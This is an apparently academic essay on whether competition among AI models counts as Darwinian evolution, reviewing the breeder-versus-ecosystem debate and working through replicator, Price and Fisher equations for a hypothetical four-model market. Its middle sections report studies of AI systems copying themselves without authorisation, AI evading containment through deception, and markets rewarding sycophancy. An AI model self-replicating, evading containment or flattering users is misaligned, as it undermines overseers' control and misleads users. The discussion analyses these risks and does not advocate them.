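The four frozen models most resemble the computer viruses. Exact copying made them the easiest case for Lewontin's conditions, but it also places them at the margin of Darwinian space. They may be marginal in other ways too. A host can send more requests to a server that already runs Model D, so D can grow as an empire does, without anything resembling a birth. And if D grew because its developer signed a contract with a large host, its success depended little on its own characteristics. The difference between selection and sorting then becomes a matter of degree, a less sharp distinction than Vrba and Gould's.

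In practice, copying errors won't supply the missing variation. Boudry and Friederich note that cells miscopy about one letter of DNA in 100,000, and that proofreading and repair cut this rate by at least a factor of a hundred. The remaining errors are enough for evolution to work with. Digital files also suffer occasional errors, but a host can compare copied weights with the original and copy them again if a single bit differs.

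Boudry and Friederich expect new variation in AI to come mainly from engineers, who have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Such variation can arrive in leaps, as when a company designs a system from scratch, and it can cross between lineages, because companies borrow ideas from competitors. Both features take AI further from the paradigm cases of natural selection, in which offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them slightly. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. That may be true of natural selection as an explanation, but new traits can still appear in tangled lineages. If ten companies adopt a feature invented at another, for example, eleven teams can try to improve it.

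They think who does the selecting matters more than where variation comes from, and they compare AI systems to domesticated species. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. For example, GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that then competed.

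Domestication meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as evolution in the wild does, yet it has produced meek, obedient dogs, because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. He used the minimal definition to show that AI qualifies, but his prediction of selfishness relies on blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

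This argument is about which traits selection will favour, and it assumes a supply of new variation. Domestication has produced many traits that the wild ancestors lacked, which is why Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with it. As he put it, "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". If no new variations appeared, a breeder could pick the tamest animal from the original litter but could go no further. Customers choosing among four frozen models are similarly limited to the traits those models already have, unless a developer releases a new one.

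Boudry and Friederich also consider whether AI could "go feral" and copy itself without human supervision. They would take this danger seriously, but they note in passing that such systems would start to evolve by natural selection only if there were also a source of variation. A frozen model that escaped and copied itself exactly onto a million machines would be a very harmful computer virus, but by their own list of marginal cases, it would not build new traits.

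### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 20 April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge.

Their main distinction is between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, which is nearly what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, and control erodes. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these programs competed for memory and processing time over many generations and developed parasitism, deception and arms races without anyone selecting for them.

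Müller and colleagues include new variation in what they mean by evolvable, and they describe its sources more specifically than Hendrycks did. Their breeder examples include methods that alter prompts or whole models, test the results and keep the best. Engineers have used one family of such methods, genetic algorithms, since the 1960s. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the biologists' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds two sources that organisms mostly lack. Evolvable AI could pass on traits it acquired while in use, and it could improve its function by design, without relying on chance.

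The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Müller and colleagues describe, changes the program around a language model while the model's weights stay fixed. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model rewrite that agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Some changes can make the agents better at writing code, which improves later rewriting. The system produces no new types if a type is a set of weights, but it continually produces them if a type is an agent. Under the second definition, Neander's mechanism applies in full, because later improvements can build on each improved agent.

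Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests, and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. He seems to be right, which makes the machine a breeder scenario. It is still a case of successor selection, because new traits can keep appearing whether or not humans set the goal. A process with a fixed goal may well produce many new ways to reach it.

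Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for larger ears, and neither trait made the organism harder to manage. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive capacity, and Müller and colleagues argue in *Evolvable AI* that humans stay in control because of their greater cognitive capacity. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are as easy to switch off as ever. But chess programs only play chess, which weakens the comparison. A system that can write software and use other people's computers has abilities that could make it harder to stop, even if it has no wish to escape.

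On either view, the worry is about capacities that keep growing, so it depends on new models. Their argument that imperfect attempts to contain an evolving AI would favour whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, also depends on new models. With a fixed set of types, a purge would remove the easy ones and leave the one that is hardest to remove. A second purge of the same kind would accomplish little, but the remaining type would be no harder to remove than before.

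Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Where developers publish weights, anyone can copy and modify a model cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of people made their own, often unconscious, choices, and dogs diverged in many directions as a result. He thinks varied selectors make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type.

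People who choose among AI models could be seen as either breeders or part of the environment, and the choice of description hardly matters for the supply of new traits. A thousand people who each retrain a published model are a thousand sources of new variation, while a thousand who run it unchanged still act as selectors but add no variation.

### The letters in PNAS

Boudry condensed his critique into a letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat. In a passage the reply quotes, Boudry argues that the "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" is overstated.

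Müller and colleagues answered first with the precautionary principle. They say that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that people who apply the principle count the dangers of a new technology but ignore what is lost by going without it, as with nuclear power. This exchange is about policy and depends little on whether competition among AI models is evolution.

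The reply argues that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. Boudry grants that this is probably true, and notes that for millennia breeders chose dogs by how they looked and acted, without knowing any genetics.

A fixed set of models can become more dangerous as its market shares shift. Suppose that Model D has had a dangerous flaw from the start, which shows up once in a billion requests. As D's share more than doubles over the year, so does the fraction of the market's traffic exposed to the flaw. Customers chose D for the tasks it completes, but their choice also spread the flaw, just as selecting small balls in Sober's toy also selected green ones.

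In their reply, Müller and colleagues also discuss how near the threat is. They cite studies in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves without authorisation. They concede that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but say that it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. AI systems would complete the transition by replicating with heritable variation, which means making copies that differ from the original in ways that later copies inherit. Exact self-copying, which computer viruses achieved decades ago, doesn't meet that condition. Müller and colleagues say that growing capabilities, helped by deception, could lead to heritable variation.

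Boudry claims more than his case needs when he responds to the point about deception. He says that a moth's deceptive markings affect whether its genes spread, but that how well a deployed language model deceives people has no effect on whether it spreads. That is hard to reconcile with a market in which customers choose among models. If a model gives wrong answers so confidently that users come back, hosts will run more copies of it. This feedback is weak and goes through people, but it is selection, even among frozen models. Boudry's stronger point is that no one has shown deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations and passing on their deceptiveness. That would be Darwinian evolution, which again requires descendants that differ from their ancestors.

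He also observes that when a model behaves badly, its developer retrains it and selects against the fault in later releases, which he calls "domestication working as advertised". Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* makes a similar point about chatbots that encourage suicide, whose makers would rush to update them. Where a developer moves every customer to the corrected version, competition does not remove the old version, and the change is transformational in Levins and Lewontin's sense. The new type enters the market because an engineer set out to fix something, and market share plays a part only if complaints or lost sales prompted the repair.

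Other researchers have found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply, say that regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model. That seems the right place to look, because agents can change while the weights they run on do not. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, argue that the arguments on all sides are largely abstract and don't make clear when and how selection will occur.

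### Consumers as a selection pressure

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a more cheerful account in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. If he prefers OpenAI's model to DeepSeek's, his money helps OpenAI produce more of what is succeeding, his example may influence others, and he will probably buy the company's next model too. In that sense the model "reproduces" when it pleases him. This selects for usefulness and also for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and Cowen says both already show up in the data.

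Cowen contrasts the market for AI models with the choice of mates. Some women may prefer men who sleep around, because their sons may do the same and spread the women's genes, so a preference can persist even though it is bad for the people who have it. He sees nothing comparable in the market for AI and thinks the pressures on models are relatively benign. But his own example of sycophancy is close to a counterexample, because flattery may serve customers badly and still bring them back.

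Part of Cowen's account applies even to frozen models. Customers who like flattery will shift traffic to the most flattering model on sale, which requires no new variation. His account of the next generation does require new variation, which he attributes to the company spending its revenue on another model. He leaves open how closely that model will resemble the last. A customer who buys it because the previous one was good is rewarding the company's reputation. If the company used different data and a different training method, the new model may lack the trait the customer liked. If it does, the purchase will have funded new variation without passing that trait on.

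Cowen worries about armies as buyers of AI models. He expects them to value obedience to an extreme degree, as well as effectiveness at killing, and to fund models that have both. He places the danger in the people giving the orders, and he suggests that a larger consumer market might act as a counterweight. Consumers usually choose among existing models, while a defence ministry can pay a developer to build one with a trait that no available model has.

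## What the equations predict when types and growth rates are fixed

When customers choose among finished models, only the models' shares change. Those shares can be calculated exactly from the types that exist, their starting shares, and their growth rates. The example below has four frozen models, each growing at a steady rate, and no new releases. Its numbers are invented, and the capability score stands for the result of any test that depends only on a model's weights.

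| Model | Growth rate per week | Capability score | Share, week 0 | Share, week 52 | Share, week 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 60% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 155 | 25% | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 160 | 14% | 26.4% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 158 | 1% | 42.7% | 96.6% |

A growth rate of 0.02 means a model's traffic grows by about 2% a week. Model 3 has the best score, but Model 4 grows fastest, perhaps because it costs its hosts less to run.

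### The replicator equation

Let *N*ᵢ be the number of tokens a day that model *i* processes, *N* the total for the market, and *p*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ/*N* the model's share. A constant growth rate *r*ᵢ means that d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ*N*ᵢ. The total then grows at the rate *R* = Σ*p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, which is the average of the four growth rates weighted by share. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom, so the share of model *i* grows at the rate *r*ᵢ − *R*:

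d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*)

This is the replicator equation. Baez (2021) derives it from counts in the same way in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, and also allows growth rates to depend on how common each type is.

In week 0 the average growth rate is 0.0116, so Model 4's share rises by 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.0116), or about 0.09 percentage points a week, while Model 3's rises by 0.40 points. Anyone judging by the first week's gains would pick Model 3 as the likely winner.

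The equation looks hard to solve because *R* depends on every share at once. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, leaves the solution as an exercise, with the hint to look for a change of variable. Going back from shares to counts works, because the counts don't affect one another. Each *N*ᵢ simply grows by the factor exp(*r*ᵢ*t*), and dividing by the total gives

*p*ᵢ(*t*) = *p*ᵢ(0) exp(*r*ᵢ*t*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ(0) exp(*r*ⱼ*t*)

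For Model 4 in week 52, the numerator is 0.01 × exp(5.2) = 1.81. The denominator, summed over all four models, is 4.24, so Model 4's share is 43%. Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, proves that a given starting distribution has only one solution. He also shows that the formula still holds when growth rates vary over time, provided *r*ᵢ*t* is replaced by the growth accumulated so far.

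Models 2 and 3 each gain share until the market's average growth rate overtakes their own. This happens at about week 20 for Model 2 and about week 41 for Model 3, which then holds 29%. Although Model 2 processes eight times as many tokens in week 104 as in week 0, its share falls from 25% to 0.6%. Model 4 becomes the largest model in week 44 and holds a majority from week 56.

Total traffic multiplies by 340 over the two years, which no real market could sustain for long. The shares don't depend on this growth, because an amount subtracted from all four growth rates cancels out of the formula. Shares in a market that has run out of chips would follow the same path if the shortage lowered every model's growth rate by the same amount. Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, worked through several ways in which crowding might limit a population of two types. They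 reached the same equation for shares whether the total stayed constant or grew as the better type spread. When the types differed only in how well they tolerated crowding, the better type's advantage changed during the takeover, but by only 1% if the tolerances differed by 1%.

### Why a share of zero stays at zero

In the replicator equation, a type's share multiplies everything else on the right-hand side, so a type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, however fast it would have grown. Evolutionary game theorists call the equation non-innovative for this reason.

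Suppose a fifth model would grow at 0.20 a week. If it starts with a billionth of the market, it overtakes Model 4 in about week 161. If it starts with nothing, Model 4 keeps the market forever. For the case of two types, Krug notes that the better type stays at zero if it starts there, but that this resting point is unstable because any positive share, however small, grows. A type can therefore become dominant from a negligible share, but not from zero. Its rise may look like the arrival of something new to an observer who tracks only the leading models.

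### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks each type's share, while the Price equation, an accounting identity, tracks how the average of a trait changes between two dates. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it from little more than definitions.

Let *p*ᵢ be model *i*'s share at the earlier date and *p*ᵢ′ the share of the later market that descends from model *i*. Frank insists on descent here: a copy that has changed along the way still counts towards the model it came from. The ratio *w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ′/*p*ᵢ is the model's growth factor relative to the market's. Let *Z*ᵢ be the model's trait at the earlier date, *Z*ᵢ′ the average trait among its later copies, and Δ*Z*ᵢ the difference. The change in the market average is

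Σ*p*ᵢ′*Z*ᵢ′ − Σ*p*ᵢ*Z*ᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ*p*ᵢ′*Z*ᵢ splits this into two sums:

Σ(*p*ᵢ′ − *p*ᵢ)*Z*ᵢ + Σ*p*ᵢ′Δ*Z*ᵢ

Since *p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, the left-hand sum equals Σ*p*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)*Z*ᵢ. The average of *w* is 1, so this is the covariance of *w* and *Z*. The right-hand sum is the average of *w*Δ*Z* at the earlier shares. Together they make the Price equation:

change in the average of *Z* = Cov(*w*, *Z*) + E(*w*Δ*Z*)

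Biologists often call the second term the transmission term, because changes between parent and offspring go into it.

Between weeks 0 and 52, the average capability score in the four-model market rises from 152.73 to 156.90. Because the models are copied exactly, Δ*Z* is zero for all four, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance term equals the whole gain of 4.17 points.

Suppose instead that hosts compressed Model 4 to save memory, which lowered the score of its later copies to 154. The covariance would still be 4.17, but the transmission term would be 0.427 × (−4) = −1.71, so the average would rise by only 2.46 points. The compressed copies would also count as a new type under the definition of a type.

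Frank warns that the transmission term includes everything the covariance leaves out, such as new food supplies and lightning strikes. Exact copying therefore removes that term only for traits that the weights determine. If *Z* is customer satisfaction and customers' expectations rise during the year, Δ*Z* is negative for every model, even though no weights have changed.

Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the Price equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Frank, who thinks he was the first to use the phrase, meant that the equation expresses the same quantity in another form, as much useful mathematics does. The equation alone doesn't predict anything about AI models. The prediction comes from adding the fact that copies of frozen weights are exact, which removes the part of the change due to differences between a model and its copies.

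The Price equation can't predict later weeks on its own. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* credits Lewontin with noticing this first. Finding the average score in week 53 requires the covariance between score and growth rate in week 52, which depends on further statistics of the shares, which in turn depend on others. When the set of types is fixed and their growth rates are known, the replicator equation solves this problem by giving every type's share at every date.

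### Fisher's theorem

Over a very short interval the Price equation takes a continuous form, which Karev also uses:

d(average of *Z*)/d*t* = Cov(*r*, *Z*) + E(d*Z*/d*t*)

Now let the trait be the growth rate itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

d*R*/d*t* = Var(*r*) + E(d*r*/d*t*)

If no type's growth rate changes, the last term is zero, and the average growth rate increases at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates. This is the usual reading of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Baez notes that this reading holds only under restrictive conditions, such as constant growth rates, and that this started a long controversy. George Price, and later Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards, argued that Fisher meant the theorem to describe only the part of the change that the variance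 accounts for.

Exact copying alone does not make the last term vanish for AI models, because a model's growth rate depends on its price and on competing models as well as on its score, which copying preserves. The theorem requires the separate assumption that growth rates stay fixed, which is stipulated in the example.

| | Week 0 | Week 52 | Week 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth rate per week | 0.0116 | 0.0567 | 0.0978 |
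| Variance in growth rates | 0.00029 | 0.00155 | 0.00015 |
| Average capability score | 152.73 | 156.90 | 158.02 |

Krug describes selection as ending when the fittest type has taken over and the variance has fallen to zero, but the variance can rise before it falls. In the example it rises more than fivefold, because the fastest-growing model starts out rare, and it peaks at almost exactly week 52. A market whose average is improving faster every month may therefore still have a fixed set of models.

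The four starting shares and growth rates determine how much selection will raise the average growth rate in total. The average rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates, so the variance summed over all future time equals the final average minus the starting one, which is 0.10 − 0.0116 = 0.0884. About half of this increase occurs by week 52 and more than 97% by week 104.

Baez's version doesn't require constant growth rates. If you square each type's rate of change in share, divide by that share, and add up the results, the sum always equals the variance in growth rates. In general, then, the variance measures how fast the make-up of a population is changing, whether or not anything improves.

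### The ceiling

The average score is a weighted average of four fixed numbers, and the weights add up to 1. It cannot exceed the largest of the four:

Σ*p*ᵢ*Z*ᵢ ≤ *Z*max Σ*p*ᵢ = *Z*max = 160

This argument doesn't use the growth rates. It holds even if prices swing every week, customers choose badly, or one model wins through a contract, so it covers every kind of sorting as well as selection. The average can rise above 160 only if somebody adds a model that scores more than 160 or alters one of the four models.

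The average score in the four-model market never reaches 160, the score of the best model. In the exact solution, the share of the fastest-growing model, Model 4, approaches 100%, so the average approaches Model 4's score of 158. The average first passes 158 in week 87 because Model 3, which scores higher, still has some traffic. It peaks at 158.02 around week 101, then falls slowly back towards 158 as Model 3 disappears. Fisher's theorem guarantees a rise only in the average growth rate, not in other traits such as score. If Model 4 had scored 140, the same growth rates would eventually have taken the average from 152.55 down towards 140.

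When models tie for the highest growth rate, they all stay in use. If Model 3 also grew at 0.10 a week, it would keep its 14-to-1 lead over Model 4 indefinitely, and the average score would settle at 159.87. Selection would then stop, even though the two models have different scores, because their growth rates are equal.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves the corresponding result for separate generations. Without mutation, the average growth factor rises each generation by the variance in growth factors divided by their mean. It keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain, when it equals the highest growth factor in the original population.

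### Traits that vary continuously

A market with four models has only four scores. Biologists often study traits such as height, which can take any value in a range, and for these traits one can ask how fast the spread around the average shrinks.

Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, model competitors that meet in pairs, with payoffs that determine how fast each type grows. They assume that the payoff is quadratic in the competitors' traits and that the traits are initially normally distributed. In general, a type's growth rate then depends on its opponents. With a single trait, however, the payoff reduces to one competitor's rating minus the other's. Every type faces the same average opponent, so the same amount is subtracted from each type's growth rate, and the shares change exactly as they would with fixed growth rates.

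That makes it possible to get the result from the replicator solution. Suppose that a type's growth rate falls off with the square of its distance from some ideal value, at a steepness *h*. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of such a quadratic gives a narrower bell curve, with variance

*v*(*t*) = 1/(1/*v*(0) + *ht*)

With a starting variance of 1 and *h* = 0.05 a week, the variance is 0.28 after 52 weeks and 0.16 after 104. In the long run, doubling the time halves the variance. It approaches zero much more slowly than in the four-model market, where variance eventually falls exponentially, because a continuous range contains types arbitrarily close to the ideal.

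Cebra and Strang also add mutation to their model as a steady diffusion of traits. The variance then stops shrinking at a level above zero, where mutation adds variance as fast as selection removes it. In the one-trait example, mutation that added 0.0005 to the variance each week would hold it at 0.1. In this model, a population therefore needs a source of new differences to stay varied under steady selection.

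The spread shrinks only if payoffs curve downwards, so that there is a best value to settle on. If they curve upwards in any direction, the spread grows without limit in a finite time, even without mutation. This can happen despite the ceiling because the bell curve gives every possible value a positive share from the start, however tiny, so the model always contains a more extreme type whose share can grow. A real population has a most extreme member. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, report Ewens's estimate that the best of a million individuals is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Without new variation, that would be the ceiling for a population of that size.

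### What it costs to start small

While slower models still hold part of the market, the market grows more slowly than it would if it consisted entirely of Model 4. The gap is *r*₄ − *R*, which is 0.0884 in week 0. By the replicator equation, that gap is also the growth rate of Model 4's share, in other words the rate of change of ln *p*₄. Adding it up from the start until Model 4 has the whole market gives

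total growth forgone = ln(1) − ln *p*₄(0) = ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6

The market ends up a hundredth of the size it would have reached if every customer had used Model 4 from the first day, because Model 4 started with 1% of the market. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

The total depends only on Model 4's starting share, not on the growth rates. If all four growth rates were half as large, the weekly gap would be half as wide, but the takeover would take twice as long, so the total would be the same. Kimura and Crow note that the fastest type's advantage may even change from one generation to the next, as long as it stays positive. Each tenfold increase in Model 4's share adds 2.3 to the total, so growing from 1% to 10% adds as much as growing from 10% to 100%. By week 52, when Model 4 has 43% of the market, more than four-fifths of the total has already accumulated.

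J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, reached this result in 1957 and called it the cost of natural selection. He counted "selective deaths", which are deaths that occur because an individual lacks the better gene, and included the offspring that such individuals fail to have. Matheson and colleagues explain that in a population of constant size whose members carry one copy of each gene, a gene that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 needs selective deaths equal to about nine times the population, spread over many generations, to take over.

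The mathematician William Feller objected that the cost could be much smaller than Haldane had calculated if one counted the actual fall in numbers of the worse type. By that measure, the cost in the four-model market is zero, since no model's traffic falls in any week. Kimura and Crow replied that Haldane was interested in proportions, not numbers. Proportions seem more useful for AI models, because a market can lose a lot of possible growth without any developer losing a customer. Kimura and Crow add that a cost in this sense isn't necessarily bad.

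Haldane's next step is more disputed. He assumed that at most about 10% of deaths could be selective and concluded that a species could replace one gene with another only about once in 300 generations. Matheson and colleagues tested the 10% figure on survival data for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, grown in eight environments. In all eight, a much higher proportion of deaths contributed to adaptation. They accept that each replacement requires a certain number of selective deaths, but they reject a single general speed limit.

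They also describe a model by Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein in which the speed depends on *k*, the number of offspring each adult can produce. The shortest possible time between replacements is ln(1/*p*₀)/ln *k* generations, where *p*₀ is the starting share. With a starting share of 1%, that is 48 generations if *k* = 1.1 and two if *k* = 10. A host that can load Model 4 onto all its servers overnight has a very large *k*, so for AI models the starting share determines the cost but does little to delay replacement. How soon customers are willing to switch probably matters more.

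*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how Motoo Kimura recognised that Haldane's cost is exactly the information a population gains by fixing a gene. Karev's measure of information, which compares the current shares with the starting ones, gives the same 4.6 when Model 4 has taken over. In bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), this is log₂(100), or 6.6. Even a market that starts with a thousand equally common models gains only about 10 bits when one of them takes over. The models' weights hold far more information than that, but it came from training.

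In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits of genetic information in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. This rough estimate rests on a theoretical principle for the size of the substitution load, the loss of fitness while selection replaces one gene with another. No starting population could supply that much information, so mutation had to keep providing rare new genes, each of which added ln(1/*p*₀) as it spread.

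### Losing the best type by chance

The replicator equation lets a type's share be any number, however small. Real customers and servers come in whole numbers, so a type with few of them can disappear by chance even if it grows fastest on average.

The Moran model, which Krug uses to show this, keeps a population at a constant size *N*. At each step it picks one member to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness, adds an identical copy, and then removes a member at random. Eventually one type has the whole population. If the better type has fitness 1 + *s* against 1 for the other, and starts with *n* members, the chance that it takes over is

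(1 − (1 + *s*)⁻ⁿ) / (1 − (1 + *s*)⁻ᴺ)

Suppose a market has 1,000 customers of equal size, and Model 4 has 10 of them. If, for simplicity, we treat the other three models as one competitor and let *s* = 0.10, Model 4 has a 61% chance of taking over and a 39% chance of disappearing. With only one customer, its chance of taking over would be about 9%. With 100 customers out of 10,000, the same 1% share as 10 out of 1,000, it would almost certainly take over. For a small population, the exact solution of the replicator equation therefore predicts what happens if the best type survives its early weeks.

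A rare type with an advantage is less likely to take over when luck is more uneven. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* sets out Haldane's rule of thumb that a single member with a small advantage *s* takes over with a probability of about 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With an advantage of 2% and a variance of 1, the probability is about 4%. If a few large contracts decided who gained and lost customers, and the variance rose to 10, it would fall to about 0.4%.

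Failed takeovers also reduce growth. Kimura and Crow calculate that in a population of 10,000, a gene with a 1% advantage that starts at a frequency of one in 1,000 causes an average growth loss of 7.85 for each successful takeover, compared with 6.91 if chance plays no part. The difference comes from genes that spread for a while and then vanish.

Under the replicator equation, a model that loses its last customer stays at zero market share. Its developer may still have the weights and can put the model back on the market, but the equation doesn't include that event either. If Model 4 were lost early and nobody brought it back, Model 3 would take over the market, and the average score would end at 160 instead of 158.

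## What the equations predict when growth rates change or new types appear

Model 4 was certain to take over only because the growth rates stayed fixed and nobody released a fifth model. In practice, a model may grow faster because many people already use it, customers' needs may change, and developers keep releasing models. The equations can include each of these complications separately.

### When success depends on who else is in the market

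Suppose that customers compare three models two at a time, and choose whichever is better on at least two of speed, accuracy and price.

| Model | Speed | Accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | best | middle | worst |
| Y | middle | worst | best |
| Z | worst | best | middle |

X beats Y on speed and accuracy, Y beats Z on speed and price, and Z beats X on accuracy and price. As in rock-paper-scissors, no model is best overall. Such a cycle can form only if buyers care about more than one quality. Cebra and Strang's single-trait competitors cannot form one, because their ratings put them in order.

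Let each model's growth rate be 0.1 a week times the share of the model it beats, minus 0.1 times the share of the model that beats it:

*r*X = 0.1(*p*Y − *p*Z), *r*Y = 0.1(*p*Z − *p*X), *r*Z = 0.1(*p*X − *p*Y)

The three growth rates add up to zero, and their share-weighted average is also zero, because whatever one model wins another loses. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares therefore never changes. If X starts with 50%, Y with 30% and Z with 20%, the product stays at 0.03. No share can fall to zero, because the product would then be zero. The shares also can't settle at a third each, because the product would then be 0.037. They keep cycling indefinitely, each between about 18% and 52%. X peaks, then Z, then Y, and a full cycle takes about 114 weeks.

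Growth rates in this market always differ, with a variance of 0.0004 at the start, but the average growth rate never rises. Fisher's theorem doesn't apply, because each model's growth rate falls as the model it beats becomes scarcer.

After a century of these swings, the market would still contain X, Y and Z, each as fast, accurate and expensive as at the start. The replicator equation multiplies each type's growth rate by its share, even when that rate depends on all the shares, so a fourth model that starts with no customers would never gain any. With four or more types, shares can also fluctuate irregularly without ever repeating, but no new types would appear.

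### Lock-in

Popularity can also feed on itself. Programmers write tools for the model that most people use, and a company that has built its software around one model may not want to test another. Suppose that an incumbent's growth rate is 0.1 times its own share, and a challenger's is 0.02 plus 0.1 times its own share. The challenger is better in the sense that it would grow faster if the two were equally popular. Writing *p* for its share, its growth rate minus the incumbent's is

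0.02 + 0.1*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.2*p* − 0.08

This is zero when *p* is 40%. Above that share the challenger takes over, and below it the challenger disappears.

| Challenger's starting share | Its growth rate minus the incumbent's | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.078 | falls to 0.1% in 29 weeks |
| 35% | −0.010 | falls to 5% in 62 weeks |
| 40% | 0 | stays at 40% until something disturbs it |
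| 45% | +0.010 | rises to 95% in 61 weeks |

Without the bonus for popularity, the challenger would win from any starting share above zero, although from 1% it would need 230 weeks to overtake. With the bonus, a newcomer that starts with almost no customers needs a growth-rate advantage of more than 0.1 a week, five times the challenger's. The challenger's developer could instead cut the price until its share passed 40%, then raise the price again.

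If the challenger starts at 35%, the incumbent takes over even though it is the worse model, and the average growth rate still rises from about 0.06 to 0.10. It would reach 0.12 if the challenger won. The incumbent's victory is also hard to call selection, because no difference between the models caused it. If the starting shares were swapped, the incumbent would lose.

### A changed environment

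In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao study what happens when the conditions for success change. Each individual in their population chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*, and its inherited behaviour is *f*, the probability that it chooses *a*. In each generation the environment rewards one action, the same one for everyone. Individuals who chose it have *m* offspring, and the others have none. If the environment rewards *a* with probability *p*, a large lineage with behaviour *f* has an expected logarithm of growth of

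ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

which is highest when *f* = *p*. A lineage that always chose *a* would do very well until the first generation in which *b* succeeded, when it would die out. It pays to hedge in proportion to the odds.

The odds then change permanently. Suppose that *a* used to succeed half the time and now succeeds 80% of the time. Most of the population still has the old best behaviour, 0.5, but a fraction *q*₀ happens to have the new one, 0.8. The adapted lineage's advantage per generation is

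Δ = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the growth a population loses by not behaving in the best way. Their Theorem 1 applies when inherited behaviours are fixed and only shares can change. In the long run, regret shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2Δ per generation, however rare the adapted lineage was at the start. But the expected time to cut regret to any chosen fraction of its starting value grows like ln(1/*q*₀)/Δ as the lineage's starting share, *q*₀, becomes small. They call this delay the seed penalty.

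If 1% of the population starts out adapted, the delay is about 4.61/0.193, or 24 generations. If one in a million starts out adapted, it is about 13.8/0.193, or 72 generations. The delay only triples when the adapted lineage starts out ten thousand times rarer, because the lineage grows exponentially.

The formula is Haldane's cost of selection again. The population must forgo a total of ln(1/*q*₀) in growth while the adapted lineage spreads, and it can lose at most Δ per generation on average, so the process needs at least about ln(1/*q*₀)/Δ generations. Reaching a strict regret target takes somewhat longer. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the odds went from 0.4 to 0.6 and one individual in 10,000 started out adapted. The formula gives 114 generations, and the simulated populations needed 125 on average to cut regret to a tenth and 145 to cut it to a hundredth.

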